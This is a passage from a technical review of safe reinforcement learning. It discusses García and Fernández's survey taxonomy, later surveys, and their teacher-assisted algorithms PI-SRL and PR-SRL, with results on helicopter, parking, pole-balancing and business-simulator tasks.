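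Their main criticism is that such a measure is useless until the agent has learned it. If C starts at zero, every action looks perfectly controllable until something goes wrong. Controllability is also an imperfect measure of danger. An action that always crashes the helicopter soon becomes predictable, so its C rises back towards zero and only its low Q deters the agent. Early in training, a harmless action can have large errors just because the agent's estimates are still poor.

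### Immediate and long-term danger

García and Fernández distinguish between immediate risk, which the agent has to detect and react to from the first steps of training, and long-term risk, which it can learn to anticipate. Most methods that ask for help look only at the current state. They work from the start of training but may warn too late. A helicopter 19 metres off position and drifting outwards at 4 metres per second may be in a familiar state and still be about to crash. A learned risk function, such as Geibel and Wysotzki's probability of reaching an error state, can warn earlier, but only after the agent has had enough bad experiences to learn it.

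García and Fernández propose using both. The agent would ask for help if its state is unfamiliar or if a learned measure of risk passes a threshold, so the teacher can help while that measure is still unreliable. They left this as an open problem, and their sketch of it writes the condition for controllability with the inequality backwards, as C(s, a) ≥ w, where w is now the threshold. Because C is higher for more predictable actions, the agent would call the teacher when it needs help least.

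SOOPER is similar to this proposal. Its forecast of future cost includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, so unfamiliar situations and foreseeable trouble both raise the total towards the budget. Wendl and colleagues therefore need only one threshold, but they still have to supply the safe backup policy.

### Where the two branches overlap

García and Fernández concede two overlaps between the branches besides the effect of a new objective on exploration. They say the constrained criterion could belong in the exploration branch, because the agent still maximises expected return, but they put it in the objective branch because they consider adding constraints enough of a change to the objective. They also say that controllability would move to the objective branch if a designer used it as a constraint. They separate constraints from measures such as controllability because a constraint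 must hold, at least with some fixed probability, while such a measure only makes some actions more attractive than others.

The later methods fit this division poorly. Dalal and colleagues state their task as a constrained problem, which belongs in the objective branch, but solve it by correcting individual actions, which changes exploration. SOOPER also combines the two, with a constraint on expected cost and a backup policy that acts much like a teacher. The survey's scheme treats the constraint and the means of enforcing it as alternatives, but every method that enforces a constraint during training needs both.

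### How later surveys divide the field

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the constrained problem as standard and ask five questions about it: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks exist, and which challenges remain. They divide the methods by whether the agent uses a model of its environment, and record whether each has a convergence proof. This helps an engineer who wants to know how much data a method needs, which they say earlier surveys neglected. It is less helpful on where knowledge comes from. The boundary between their categories is also unclear, since an algorithm by Miryoosefi and Jin appears in both the model-based and model-free lists.

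Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez separate what the agent optimises, how it optimises it and how it explores. They cover outside knowledge under its own heading, divided into recorded data, simulators and human knowledge, and human involvement in another section. This makes it much easier to see what a designer could supply. They also extend the 2015 definition of safe reinforcement learning to require a correct objective and a way for people to intervene, so a faulty reward function becomes part of the subject. They list Moldovan and Abbeel's method among those that use no outside knowledge, which is doubtful because its agent starts with a set of environments it considers possible.

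*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, revised in April 2026, discusses the strictness of constraints in more detail. An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step, unlike a limit on expected cost. A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may suffer permanent damage, so limiting the average is of little use. The survey notes that designers often enforce such constraints with an external filter, and a safety layer is one such filter. It also covers tasks with several agents, where one agent's safety can depend on what the others do. Its summary of the 2015 scheme gives Geibel and Wysotzki's work as the example of the constrained criterion, though García and Fernández had classified it under weighted sums.

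Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by how it avoids the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from any error, some give it enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, and some let it ask for help. García and Fernández group prior knowledge and help during training under external knowledge. The two differ considerably for someone training a real helicopter, because prior knowledge has to cover the dangers before the first flight, while a teacher has to be available throughout training.

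## Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous: PI-SRL and PR-SRL

García and Fernández's two algorithms, PI-SRL and PR-SRL, hand control to a teacher whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. The agent can check from its first step whether a state resembles any in its memory, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's agent had to crash many times before it could estimate danger.

### A risk function based on distance

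The agent's memory is a *case base*. Each case holds a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state, the agent measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance d to the nearest stored state. The state is *known* if that distance is within a threshold θ, and *unknown* if not. The risk function in the 2012 paper has only two values:

ϱ(s) = 0 if d < θ, and 1 otherwise

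Nobody has to list the error states, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything about them. García and Fernández choose θ by having the teacher perform the task once and averaging the distance between consecutive states. A known state is therefore about one ordinary step or less from a stored one. For the helicopter, θ was 0.3.

### How PI-SRL works

PI-SRL stands for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning. In the first of its two stages, the agent copies the teacher. The case base starts empty, so the first state is unknown. Whenever a state is unknown, the teacher acts and the agent stores the state and action as a case. In known states, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. When the case base is full, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

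PI-SRL's way of copying the teacher works much better than recording everything the teacher does. García and Fernández recorded 100 helicopter flights, or 600,000 cases, and the agent that imitated them crashed continually. Small differences between the stored actions and what the teacher would really have done add up, until the helicopter is in a state that no recording covers. In PI-SRL the agent does part of the flying while it copies, so it reaches such states when the teacher can still take over. With at most 49,735 cases, the agent flew without crashing and scored about −85,100 per flight, slightly worse than the teacher's −78,000.

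In the second stage the agent tries to improve on the copy. Each episode goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known one.
3. After the episode, the agent compares the total reward with its best so far. If the total is more than 5 per cent worse, it learns nothing from the episode.
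4. Otherwise, it adds the unknown states to the case base with the teacher's actions. For each known state it calculates δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the stored value, r the reward and s′ the next state. If δ is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the stored one.

If the best flight so far scored −13,940, for example, the agent learns only from flights that score above about −14,637. Crashes score far below that, so they can't corrupt a good policy. The rule's weakness is that the agent keeps actions that turned out well and ignores evidence that the same actions sometimes turn out badly. It can store a poor action because a gust of wind happened to help. García and Fernández acknowledge that this kind of update can be seen as risk-seeking, which is odd for a safety algorithm.

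The designer controls the danger through σ. García and Fernández suggest starting at 9×10⁻⁷ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. They say that PI-SRL is completely safe only if the designer stops after the first stage, in which case the policy never does better than the teacher.

### Results on four tasks

They tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Failure | Episodes per run |
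|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car behind an obstacle | 3 | 1 | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | 500 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | Pole over 12 degrees, or cart off the track | 12,000 |
| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | 4 | Crash | 5,000 |
| Running a company in SIMBA, a business simulator | 12 | 10 | Bankruptcy | 100 |

The two rival methods were Martín H. and de Lope's evolutionary method and Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which García and Fernández adapted to continuous actions. Both also started from the teacher's knowledge. The reported results are averages over ten runs of each method.

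In the parking task, the teacher takes the long way round the obstacle. With σ at 9×10⁻², the agent first shortened that route and then found a better one on the other side. This setting produced the highest total reward, 3,053.37, or about 6.1 per trial against the teacher's 4.75. It also averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, or roughly one every six trials. With σ a hundred times smaller, the car hit nothing but parked little better than the teacher. The evolutionary method eventually parked about as well as high-risk PI-SRL, but it learned more slowly and had more collisions.

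The helicopter results show the same trade-off:

| Method | Total reward over 5,000 flights | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL, medium risk (σ = 9×10⁻⁴) | −18.01×10⁷ | None |
| PI-SRL, high risk (σ = 9×10⁻³) | −7.57×10⁷ | Some |
| Evolutionary method | −7.13×10⁷ | More than high-risk PI-SRL |

García and Fernández call the performance without crashes quite weak. But the teacher's average score would add up to about −39×10⁷ over 5,000 flights, so the agent more than halved the penalty without crashing. The evolutionary method crashed only early in training, while high-risk PI-SRL crashed later.

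In the pole-balancing task, high-risk PI-SRL had fewer failures and a higher reward than the evolutionary method. It failed less often with practice, 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000. In SIMBA, where the agent competed with five hand-coded companies, the high-risk setting earned more and had fewer bankruptcies than either rival method, and the lower-risk settings had none. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent went bankrupt too rarely in SIMBA to learn what leads to bankruptcy.

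Noise in the environment can also cause collisions, even when σ is zero. The parking simulator already added random noise to the steering, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After the agent had copied the teacher, García and Fernández raised this to 0.3 and set σ to zero, so the agent added no noise of its own. The car now collided repeatedly, but its parking improved slightly because the noise carried it into unknown states where it could store more of the teacher's actions. With still more noise, it collided in every episode. So even the copied policy is safe only while the environment stays about as predictable as it was during copying.

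### Calling the teacher earlier

A step function gives a state just inside θ the same risk as one that the agent has visited a thousand times. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the teacher may therefore take over too late to prevent a crash. Their second algorithm, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), has a risk function that rises gradually:

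ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[k(d/θ − 1) + 1]))

This is now the probability that the teacher chooses the next action. The parameter k sets how steep the curve is. With θ at 0.3 and k at 6, the two algorithms compare like this:

| Distance to nearest stored state | Chance of teacher acting, PI-SRL | Chance of teacher acting, PR-SRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 83% |

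The agent draws again at every step, so if it stays at a distance of 0.27 for five steps, the chance that the teacher never acts is about 1 per cent. But beyond θ, where PI-SRL always calls the teacher, the PR-SRL agent sometimes explores on its own. The "+ 1" in the formula reduces this risk by shifting the curve to the left. Without it, the teacher's chance of acting at 0.33 would be 65 per cent. The formula in the paper has the wrong sign for this shift, which would make the teacher act later, but the paper's description and results fit a shift to the left.

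The rule for sharing control comes from Fernández and Veloso's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). Their agent follows an old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise follows the policy it is learning, with some random exploration. In their experiments, a simulated robot learned to find its way around an office. ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by 5 per cent at every step, so the old policy mostly guided the early steps. Reusing a policy for a different spot in the same room as the new goal made learning much faster, but reusing policies for very different goals made it slower than learning from scratch.

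PR-SRL replaces the old policy with the teacher, and ψ with the risk function, so control depends on the agent's state and no longer on how long the episode has lasted. It also drops the separate copying stage. Its case base starts empty, so the teacher chooses nearly all the actions at first and gradually fewer as the case base fills. García and Fernández tested this change alone by running PI-SRL without its first stage. This version performed worse than full PI-SRL at first but reached similar performance, with a similar number of failures.

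### Results without crashes

On the helicopter task, PR-SRL had no crashes with k at 1, 3 or 6, and at k = 6 its total reward was close to that of PI-SRL and the evolutionary method. Ten runs of 5,000 flights make 50,000 flights without a crash, which is strong evidence of safety in this simulator. Crashes appeared at k = 12, where the curve is nearly a step, and also when García and Fernández removed the shift to the left.

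Step counts help explain this. With k at 12 and no shift, the agent explored in unknown states on about 122 of the 6,000 steps in a flight. The shift reduced this to about 47, but raised the number of steps on which the teacher acted in a known state from about 483 to 739. A lower k makes the agent even more cautious and worsens its final performance. At k = 1, the teacher has a 50 per cent chance of acting even in a state that exactly matches a stored one.

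The SIMBA results followed the same pattern, with no bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6 and some at k = 12. At k = 6 the company did about as well as under PI-SRL, which did not prevent bankruptcy. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 1,000 episodes (ten runs of 100).

The clean record also depended partly on earlier failures. García and Fernández fixed σ at the values that had given PI-SRL its highest rewards, which they had found in experiments with crashes and bankruptcies. They acknowledge that tuning can cause the failures it is meant to prevent. They advise starting with a tiny σ and k at 1, raising k step by step, and raising σ only if no k up to 12 gives a good policy. Someone with a single real helicopter would have to follow that procedure from the beginning, and the experiments do not test it in full.

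### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

García and Fernández say that an unknown state need not be dangerous. The agent doesn't know what to do in such a state, and they argue that this makes trouble more likely. This is a reasonable default, but it makes exploration slow and local. The better parking route was unknown at first, and the agent could reach it only by extending what it knew a little at a time. García and Fernández accept that an agent that explores so close to the teacher's policy can get stuck on a mediocre one. A larger σ can help it escape, but leads to more failures.

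The opposite error, treating a familiar state as safe, is worse, because that state can be right next to an error state. In the 2012 paper, García and Fernández concede that the agent will often explore into error states where the known region borders the error region. Their results depend heavily on how close the two regions are. In the pole and helicopter tasks, reward is highest near the centre of the range, so an agent that gets better at the task also moves away from danger. In the parking task, the best route passes close to the obstacle, and high-risk PI-SRL kept hitting things. García and Fernández did not test PR-SRL on parking, so it is unclear whether a gradual risk function helps when the best policy runs close to danger. As future work, they suggested detecting when a known state can lead straight to an error state, and reducing σ when the known region is close to the error region.

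The method also needs a distance measure that reflects how similar states are. García and Fernández assume that nearby states have similar best actions, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. They chose tasks on which Euclidean distance had already worked, and they point to research on learning a better measure. But their formula gives equal weight to all twelve numbers that describe the helicopter's state, whatever their units. Three of these numbers describe its orientation as part of a quaternion, a standard way of encoding rotation. Tilting from level to the fatal limit of 30 degrees changes one of them by only about 0.26. With θ at 0.3 and everything else equal, an agent that had stored the level position would treat a tilt just past the limit as known.

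Finally, both algorithms need a safe teacher, and García and Fernández accept that many tasks may not have one. The teacher also has to be safe in states it doesn't normally reach, because the agent will call it there. A controller that never crashes on its own flights hasn't been shown to handle those states. The teacher is also needed very often, which is why the teachers were programs rather than people. In the 2019 experiments, the PI-SRL agent was in unknown states on about 667 steps per flight, or more than three million steps over 5,000 flights.

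García and Fernández also tested both algorithms with bad teachers. Both still learned a nearly optimal policy from a teacher that crashed occasionally, although neither avoided crashes. They learned far less from one that crashed constantly. In these tests, PR-SRL crashed much less often than PI-SRL and less often than the teachers.

In their survey, García and Fernández recommend this kind of risk measure. They argue that a measure of risk should work in any dangerous task, and give how much the agent knows about a state as an example. They include their own distance measure along with others, such as how often the agent has visited a state. The recommendation is partly justified, since one rule for setting θ worked on four very different tasks. But the values of θ ranged from 0.01 for parking to 100 for SIMBA, and the rule requires a teacher and a sensible measure of distance. García and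 Fernández also say that finding risk measures that carry over easily to any task is still an open problem.

### Later work on uncertainty and attacks

The 2019 paper still leaves tests in real environments to future work. García continued to work on robots, without Fernández, in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Shafie, 2020). Tuning a humanoid's walk for speed is risky because badly chosen settings can make the robot fall.

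Fernández's later papers approach unfamiliar states and risk in other ways. On his page he lists a 2023 paper on measuring uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent can't try an action to see what happens, so it needs a way to tell which of its estimates the recordings support. A 2024 paper is about detecting attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and follows a 2020 paper on learning how to attack them. In both, the danger comes from someone trying to mislead the agent. His reinforcement learning papers from 2025 and 2026 are about reducing the size of offline datasets and about market-making, which means quoting prices to both buyers and sellers. None of them has safe exploration in its title.
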